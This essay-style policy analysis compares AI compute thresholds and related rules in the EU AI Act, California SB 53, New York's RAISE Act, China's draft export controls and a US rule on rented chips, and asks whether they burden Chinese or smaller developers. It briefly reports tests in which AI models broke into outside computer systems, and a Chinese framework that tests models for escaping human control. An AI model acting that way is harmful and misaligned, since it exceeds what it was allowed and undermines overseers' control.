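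The maximum fine is €15 million or three percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Google therefore risks at most three percent of its turnover, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million risks up to 30 percent. For most of its other fines, the Act applies the lower of two limits to small companies, but small developers of general-purpose models face the higher one. The Commission may never fine a start-up anything close to the maximum. Still, this is the clearest way in which the European rules burden small companies more than large ones, and it applies to models trained with 10^23 operations or more.

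In late August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests followed several incidents in which American companies' models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions, one about model security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and the other about copyright and training data.

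Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name. It is not public which questions the Chinese companies received. Virkkunen described the companies that received the safety questions by how advanced their models were and did not mention compute, so in practice the Commission may already be using criteria other than its own compute threshold.

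She also said that Europe urgently needed its own foundation models so that it would not depend on Chinese or American ones. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, the Chongqing scholars who accused Europe of shielding its own companies from competition, could fairly quote this. It shows that the official who enforces the Act also wants European industry to catch up, but it does not show that she would bend enforcement to achieve this.

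### California and New York

Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* when he vetoed SB 1047. The final version, published in June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers prepare to replace the metric a threshold uses, as well as its value, when the technology changes.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models and named eight examples from March 2025. Three were Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B has only 32 billion parameters. By the usual approximation, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 35 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, so a law with that threshold would have missed a model that California's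 own experts counted as frontier.

California's legislators nevertheless returned to 10^26 in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer above the threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how it follows the plan. The legislators did follow part of the experts' advice by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the definitions need to change.

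California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, whereas the maximum European fine is largest, as a share of turnover, for companies with turnover below €500 million. A small laboratory that trained an enormous model would therefore escape California's heavier duties. Alibaba and Tencent would face them if they crossed the 10^26 threshold, since both have revenues far above $500 million. A company like DeepSeek might face only the lighter duties, depending on its revenue.

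The first version of New York's RAISE Act could have affected Chinese developers sooner, because it set a $5 million cost threshold for distilled copies of very large models. A developer that trained its model on the outputs of a leading American one might have fallen under the law even if its own training run used far fewer than 10^26 operations. V3 cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's narrow calculation, so a similar run could have crossed the cost threshold if the model it copied was large enough. The final version follows California's definition instead and has not yet taken effect, so it has not burdened anyone.

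### Which developers are above each threshold

Any list of the companies the thresholds burdened is partly guesswork, because most developers of closed models do not publish their training compute. The following is based on estimates and official statements so far.

| Threshold | American developers | European developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23: general-purpose model | All the leading ones | Mistral and others | DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers of large language models |
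| EU, 10^25: presumed systemic risk | OpenAI, Meta and probably Google since 2023 or 2024; others since | Probably Mistral | At least one, with an estimated 2 × 10^25; DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were below |
| California and New York, 10^26 | A handful of models by mid-2025, probably including xAI's Grok 3 | Uncertain | None as of 20 October 2026 |

The Chinese column is sensitive to small changes at 10^25 but much less so at 10^26. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 95 billion parameters active at a time, would cross the European threshold of 10^25 after about 17.5 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. It would need 175 trillion to cross the American threshold of 10^26.

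The American state laws therefore impose duties on American companies, while the European duties fall on leading and trailing companies from all three regions. Van der Geest, who works for the human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19, objects to compute thresholds partly because they concentrate too much oversight on a few dominant companies and leave too little for everyone else. Her example of a harmful system that the thresholds miss is a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud. It needed little computing power, but it discriminated against minorities and poor families and drove some people into debt.

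### The argument that Europe favours China

Paisley (2025) argues in *Weaponizing Openness* that the European threshold lets capable Chinese models through. Paisley, who had worked on cyber policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, wrote the commentary in a personal capacity for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, though the department cleared the text.

The argument starts from the EU's plan to regulate open-weight models more lightly if they fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Many of the best Western models are closed or above that threshold, while China has promoted many open-weight models. Chinese models can therefore spread in Europe with fewer duties than their Western competitors. Paisley says this "appears calculated" to suit rules like the EU's. Developers around the world who build on Chinese models come to depend on them, and the improvements these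 developers make help Chinese laboratories.

Paisley acknowledges that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but argues that it might rarely do so because examining many open-weight models takes staff, expertise and political will. Paisley also fears hidden functions that a hostile state could activate in a crisis, and compares them with Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers placed code inside American infrastructure in advance. Paisley proposes that the EU take a model's country of origin into account, and that the United States and its allies promote their own proprietary models.

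The description of who had fewer duties was largely right in May 2025. V3 was below the threshold and Llama 3.1 was above it, although both were open-weight. The claim about intention is much weaker. A shortage of chips gave Chinese developers enough reason to train efficiently, and publishing the weights attracts users regardless of European law. Any American or French developer could also have received the lighter treatment by releasing a model of that size under a suitable licence.

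Later evidence on the AI Office's staffing is mixed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But Fortune (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including DeepSeek, and the first information requests went to Chinese companies.

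Paisley's remedy would create the advantage that Chinese critics suspect. European officials can now tell a Chinese developer that the threshold is the same for everyone. They could no longer give that answer if an assessment treated Chinese origin as a risk in itself and was combined with a campaign for American proprietary models.

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues more broadly that the United States restrains Chinese AI through export controls while its allies weaken American companies with regulation. Meta, for example, spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. Under that law, the EU designated five American companies as "gatekeepers" but only one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83 percent of all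 fines under the EU's data protection law, although they supply only ten percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

ITIF argues that compliance diverts money and engineers from AI, while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home and expand where American ones are held back. It cites a RAND study in which the Chinese share of the global language model market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1.

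These figures are weak evidence about compute thresholds, which ITIF does not mention. Most concern competition and privacy law. Import shares are also a poor measure of how much personal data a company handles, so they cannot show that the fines were unfair. China's market share rose before the European duties for large models existed, and much of the rise is explained by R1 being free and good. ITIF warns of fines of up to seven percent of revenue under the AI Act, but that maximum is for prohibited uses, and developers of general-purpose models risk at most three percent. China has also required security assessments since 2023 for public chatbots that can influence opinion.

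Rules for the largest companies cost those companies money, and most of them are American. This is the opposite of the claim that such rules protect them, and it fits the record of the safety thresholds better. It would be a reason to call the thresholds unfair to American companies only if the models they did not cover were less capable or less dangerous. Some models that the 10^25 threshold did not cover were about as capable as those it did.

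### Chinese advice on entering the European market

Chinese advice to companies treats the European threshold as a condition of doing business. In August 2026, Shanghai's service platform for companies expanding abroad published a report on the AI Act by Wang Zhipeng and Qu Guangyi (2026), researchers at East China University of Political Science and Law. The city's planning office for philosophy and social sciences also appears on the cover. Wang and Qu call the report general research, and it does not set out a government position on the Act.

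They explain that a Chinese developer enters the European market whether it sells access to a model, licenses it or releases it for free. The developer keeps its duties even if it sells through a European subsidiary or importer. Before entering, most developers must appoint a representative in the EU. They must also keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

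A developer that publishes its model under a genuinely free and open licence does not have to appoint a representative, prepare the documentation or provide information to other companies. This exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. Crossing 10^25 therefore adds more work for an open-weight developer, which has to take on nearly all the duties at once, than for a closed one, which already does the paperwork and only adds the safety duties. Most of the leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so crossing the threshold adds more work for them than for OpenAI. This comparison is the best argument available to a Chinese critic of the European threshold, but Wang and Qu do not make it.

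They advise companies to track training compute, alert managers as a model approaches the threshold, and be ready to notify the Commission within two weeks. They warn that a model below 10^25 may still be covered, because the Commission has the power to designate models. They expect compliance costs to rise, but they think a company that has built these procedures for Europe can reuse them in other countries that adopt similar rules.

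Wang and Qu write that nationality is not a criterion in the Act and that there is not enough evidence that the EU will enforce it differently against Chinese companies. They still consider selective supervision possible, because the EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival" since 2019 and has made reducing its dependence on China a policy. Selective supervision would depend on officials' discretion, and a fixed number leaves them less of it than individual designation does. A Chinese company worried about selective enforcement therefore has some reason to prefer the compute threshold to the more flexible criteria that the threshold's critics recommend.

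The Shanghai report does not complain about the 10^25 threshold, but that is only weak evidence that its authors think it is fair. The report is a compliance guide for readers who want to sell products in Europe, and an author who thought the threshold unjust would still have to explain how to comply.

### Compliance costs, status and denial

There is some evidence that compliance costs favour incumbents, but only under the European rule. Its old threshold, a maximum fine that is high even for small companies, and the sharp increase in duties for open-weight developers all burden followers, including Chinese ones. Mistral, a French company, is in a similar position, so the disadvantage comes from being smaller and later rather than from being Chinese. The size of the disadvantage is unclear. Good evidence would include a Chinese developer keeping a model out of Europe because of the systemic-risk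 duties, or published compliance costs for companies of different sizes.

The same claim fails for the state laws, because their duties fall on the companies that are ahead. A better complaint about California is that its experts counted three Chinese models as frontier, but its legislators then chose a definition that, on current estimates, includes none. That loss of status could matter if American officials consult only "frontier developers" when they write the next standards. So far the label has mainly meant duties for Californian companies, and SB 53 does not stop a Chinese laboratory from marketing its model as a frontier model.

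Of the European powers, the Commission's new ability to keep a model off the market deserves the most attention, because it is stronger than anything in the two state laws and the Commission could use it selectively. Its first round of questions went to both American and Chinese companies. If it later restricted a Chinese model while leaving an equally capable and equally risky Western one on sale, the critics would have evidence for their claim, regardless of how much compute was used to train each model.

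## October and November 2026: China proposes its own threshold

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a 10^26 threshold of their own. Their Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, which the government has revised several times since 2001. Twenty-three are AI technologies, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

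The draft's threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 safety order. But that order required companies to report to their own government, while the Chinese draft limits what companies can transfer to foreigners. Its closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that Washington abandoned before anybody had to comply with it.

### A draft with one duty already in force

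The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class in Chinese data law), tools that generate malicious code, and AI agents for sensitive systems such as defence. The licensing requirement would cover, among other things, the "core technology" of China's largest and best models, including their weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner even if the finished model never left China.

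The public comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later the law firm still described the additions as proposals, so no exporter yet needed a licence under them.

Registration, however, has been compulsory since the day of the announcement. *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency etnet, reports that a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports they have begun but not completed. When registering, a company must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal.

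ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The ministry gives nearly the same reason in its published questions and answers, which the Chinese technology site IT Home reproduced, saying it wants to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to prevent risks in the meantime. The US Treasury had made a similar case for its notification threshold of 10^23.

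The rule on foreign control would have applied to Meta's deal to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had it reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that similar sales would in future need an export licence, even if the company had moved to another country.

### What each test catches

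A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any of three tests. The first two rows of the table follow ChinaTalk's count, which uses Epoch AI's estimates as of 20 October.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None; the largest are at about 2 × 10^25 | Undercounts mixture-of-experts models |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Developers can choose a slightly smaller number |
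| "World-leading" ability, meaning a global top-ten rank | Depends on the ranking; probably several, including some from DeepSeek | Rankings disagree, and the draft names no ranking body |

Accounts of the draft disagreed about how the tests fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, applied the parameter and ranking tests only to models trained on "important data", a sensitive class below core data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as a separate ground for control, with its own exceptions. One exception covers models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total, if the developer also meets several safety conditions, but the firm says these models can still fall under the parameter and ranking tests. The firm's reading is more likely to be right because it goes through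 the draft item by item. Under that reading, the tests are much broader.

No model meets the compute test for now, partly because mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, uses about four percent.

The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by all the parameters and all the tokens gives 3.4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. If LongCat-2.0 uses the same share of its parameters as Qwen, the figure falls to about 1.3 × 10^25. The lower figure is correct if the ministry means operations that the chips actually perform, but given the 25-fold difference, a developer would still want the ministry to confirm that in writing.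 Xie and Ren of Han Kun had found a similar gap in the American investment rule, which does not settle whether the count for a product includes the model it is built on.

The parameter test has the opposite bias. It treats a model as large even if most of it is idle at any moment, so it suits an industry that builds sparse models because chips are scarce. A developer can avoid the threshold by stopping just below two trillion parameters, and loses little capability if the last few billion add little.

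LongCat-2.0 falls below both numbers, but the ranking test might still cover it. LongCat-2.0 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two software engineering benchmarks, and a model can qualify by ranking in the top ten on a single measure. According to ChinaTalk, the measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the rankings can come from Chinese or foreign testers or large industrial platforms.

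DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters in October, so only its rank would bring it under the draft. In a 2026 ranking of 21 models by the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, reported by the Hong Kong news site HK01, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other Chinese models were grouped closely around fifth place, behind four American models. The draft could therefore cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3, possibly for its training efficiency alone. Nobody involved in the drafting is on record as saying that DeepSeek was the reason.

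A Chinese model may soon meet the compute test for the first time. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. A ten-trillion-parameter model as sparse as Qwen3.8 would use about 400 billion parameters per token and would reach 10^26 operations after 42 trillion tokens, not many more than Meituan used. Alibaba would need enough chips, and the American rule of November directly affects its access to them.

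### Open weights and access from abroad

The draft exempts technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, from its controls. A developer that wants to publish something new would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as "即报即出", meaning roughly that the company can export as soon as it files the paperwork. Companies would also get automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for computing centres they build and run abroad themselves.

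ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release very large models before the rules become final. It also notes that publishing weights leaves the training data, data-processing software and training code private. A developer can therefore release a model's weights and still keep much of the technology the draft protects.

Selling access to a model is even less restricted. Foreign customers could use a covered model through an app, a website or a programming interface without this counting as a technology export, because the model stays on the Chinese company's servers. Installing the model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export. Installing it on a cloud the Chinese company owns abroad would also count, but could qualify for an automatic licence.

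The American government had gone further in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, says the government later lifted the restrictions. While in force, they applied even to people who only wanted to use the models, whom the Chinese draft does not restrict.

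### The appeal to international practice

The ministry says that it consulted "international practice" (国际通行做法). ChinaTalk quotes the phrase in its discussion of the 10^26 threshold and translates it as "internationally accepted standards", which makes it sound as if the ministry was explaining the number. In the ministry's text, the phrase appears earlier, in a more general statement that all major economies control exports of AI, biomedical and solar technology to some degree and that China is following common practice by doing the same. The ministry doesn't explain where 10^26 came from.

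The appeal would be weak as a claim about the number. The only export rule with that threshold was the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework, and the June order to Anthropic named particular models instead of setting a threshold. Chinese officials may plausibly have taken the number from the think tank CCID's translation of the framework, but this is not established.

The two rules are also alike in controlling model weights but exempting open ones. Both treat a model as no longer needing protection once others have caught up with it. BIS's threshold would have risen whenever someone published a better open model, and the Chinese ministries promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are "not advanced or outdated".

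### Definitions based on danger

Other Chinese institutions had already defined dangerous AI by what it can do. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "red lines" for dangers no developer should accept and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Researchers test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, manipulate people, or escape human control. They also consider where the model will run and who might misuse it.

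The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone a developer can release it with ordinary monitoring, in the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards, and in the red zone development or release should stop. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found none in the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Training compute did not determine the models' zones. The framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot enforce it against other developers.

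Parts of Announcement 48 work in a similar way. The draft's criteria for agents cover how long a chain of tasks the system can carry out, its accuracy and success rate, and how well it can operate other software. Separate entries cover malicious code and AI that finds software flaws. The ministry's safety argument mostly concerns these entries. Its only specific example is AI that generates malicious code, which could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems.

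That argument fits the size and ranking tests less well. A model could qualify because it is popular, cheap to train or among the ten safest in the world, none of which makes it dangerous. Fear of misuse is also hard to reconcile with how easy open release would be. A company could get automatic approval to publish its weights online for anyone to download, but might need a full licence to install the same model for a single foreign bank.

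The aim of protecting valuable know-how explains these choices better. ChinaTalk puts the large-model controls among those that mainly protect intellectual property, though it adds that Xi Jinping does not separate this aim from national security. In a 2020 speech, Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". American officials likewise treated technological leadership as part of national security when they wrote the AI Diffusion Framework.

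### Inconsistency or ordinary self-interest

In January 2025 the Commerce Ministry objected to American export controls on "model parameters". In October 2026 it proposed requiring a licence to export them. This is the clearest inconsistency in the Chinese position, and it concerns export controls more than thresholds. Chinese officials had never criticised the American threshold numbers much, so adopting one contradicted little of what they had said before.

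The ministry has a partial defence. It had also complained that Washington was interfering in trade between China and third countries, and it says its own draft is not aimed at any country, whereas American rules name China. But the draft does favour some countries. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, when they build skills, share technology or write rules together. That preference is mild compared with the AI Diffusion Framework's division of countries into three groups, but both reward countries for aligning with the government that wrote the rules.

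Chinese scientists who attacked the belief in computing power have less reason to object to the draft. Li Guojie complained that Americans treated enormous compute as the only route to advanced AI. The draft uses compute as one of three alternative criteria, and the other two cover models developed with less of it.

China's proposal fits the cynical view that there is no inconsistency to explain, because governments draw such lines wherever the lines help them. The parameter test fits what Chinese companies build, and the promise to drop technologies that are no longer advanced also supports this view. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had argued in 2024 that China should use its lead to write its own standards, and an export catalogue is one way to do that. But the cynical view fails as a general rule, because the earliest American threshold, Biden's reporting requirement,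 was so high that at first it could only burden American companies.

The draft protects China's lead over other countries, but it first burdens the Chinese companies that hold that lead. Alibaba and Moonshot AI would need licences that smaller rivals would not, and Bloomberg's reporters expected the rules to hamper companies training ever larger models. American companies had complained about the AI Diffusion Framework for similar reasons.

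Still, the large companies had a say, as the ministry states that it listened to the "main companies" before publishing the draft. The draft's rules on foreign control may also help them indirectly. If a start-up with valuable technology can no longer easily sell itself to Meta, most of its remaining possible buyers are big Chinese companies. This is the most plausible way the draft could protect incumbents inside China, although there is no sign that the ministries intended it.

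Foreign analysts mostly read the draft as a move in a contest between governments. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that it would not remain passive while relations with the West became steadier. A new registration duty took effect the same day, which makes it hard to accept the ministry's description of the revision as routine.

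### The American rule on rented chips

A month later the United States tightened its own controls, again without counting training operations. On 16 November BIS released a rule on data centres outside the United States that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework and requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

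The rule does have a threshold, but for the capacity of the data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units come to

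12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, which real training runs never reach, such a cluster would need about five months for 10^25 operations and more than four years for 10^26. The rule therefore applies long before a Chinese company has enough rented capacity to train a model that California would call frontier.

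The US rule also requires a licence when somebody else uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. But ChinaTalk reports that the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos, and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

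ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, each tenth of this rented supply that the rule cuts off would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so cutting off half would delay it by more than five months. ChinaTalk calls these figures rough, and they depend on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces the rule. They measure computing power, not model quality. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, so losing rented Nvidia chips would not end large-scale training in China.

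If the rule works, it will keep Chinese models under 10^26 for longer. The compute test in China's own draft would then cover few models, and the parameter and ranking tests would matter more.

Beijing replied the next day. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders, but also asked for talks. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and accused the United States of unreasonably suppressing China's high-tech industries. Neither ministry discussed the 12 million units.

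Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the same state newspaper that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments were driving American containment policy. This explains the policy's timing better than its aim, but there is some evidence for it. Members of Congress were attacking the Commerce Department for failing to stop chip smuggling, and two other bodies wrote the department's rule.

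The Chinese government also had reasons to hold back. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a choice between waiting and retaliating, which would put a fragile trade truce at risk. Investors expected some Chinese companies to lose and others to gain. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than six percent at their lowest that day, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as nine percent.

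### How large a lead is enough

The rule came during an American argument about slowing AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to allow time to slow down safely.

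Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the British research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and fears that the need to get ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Much of Qian's article disputes the evidence that China is about to overtake the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian attributes the American attitude to anxiety and does not accuse anyone of using safety as a pretext.

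Amodei's reasoning is coherent if Chinese developers would keep going while American ones slowed down, because a bigger American lead would then give them more time. But it makes a slowdown depend on a lead whose size nobody has defined, and a company in Amodei's position would gain commercially from the chip controls and distillation limits meant to produce that lead. A compute threshold has faults, but everyone can at least tell when it has been crossed.

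Qian wrote for an American newsletter from a British institution, so this view comes from outside the Chinese system. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave an inside view in August, two months before the Chinese draft. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai says that both American parties want to preserve the US advantage over China and disagree only about how. Cai places Anthropic among the companies that put this advantage ahead of short-term revenue.

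Cai also describes a complaint from American start-ups and their investors that safety rules favour incumbents. They fear that only large companies can afford model registration, safety evaluations and legal liability. Cai does not extend the complaint to Chinese companies or mention compute thresholds.

Cai and Qian disagree about the size of the American lead. Cai thinks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows that the gap is narrowing and that chip controls have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, although Moonshot admits that the best American models are still ahead. Qian thinks China has stayed months behind. Neither expects a change in the gap to persuade Washington to relax.
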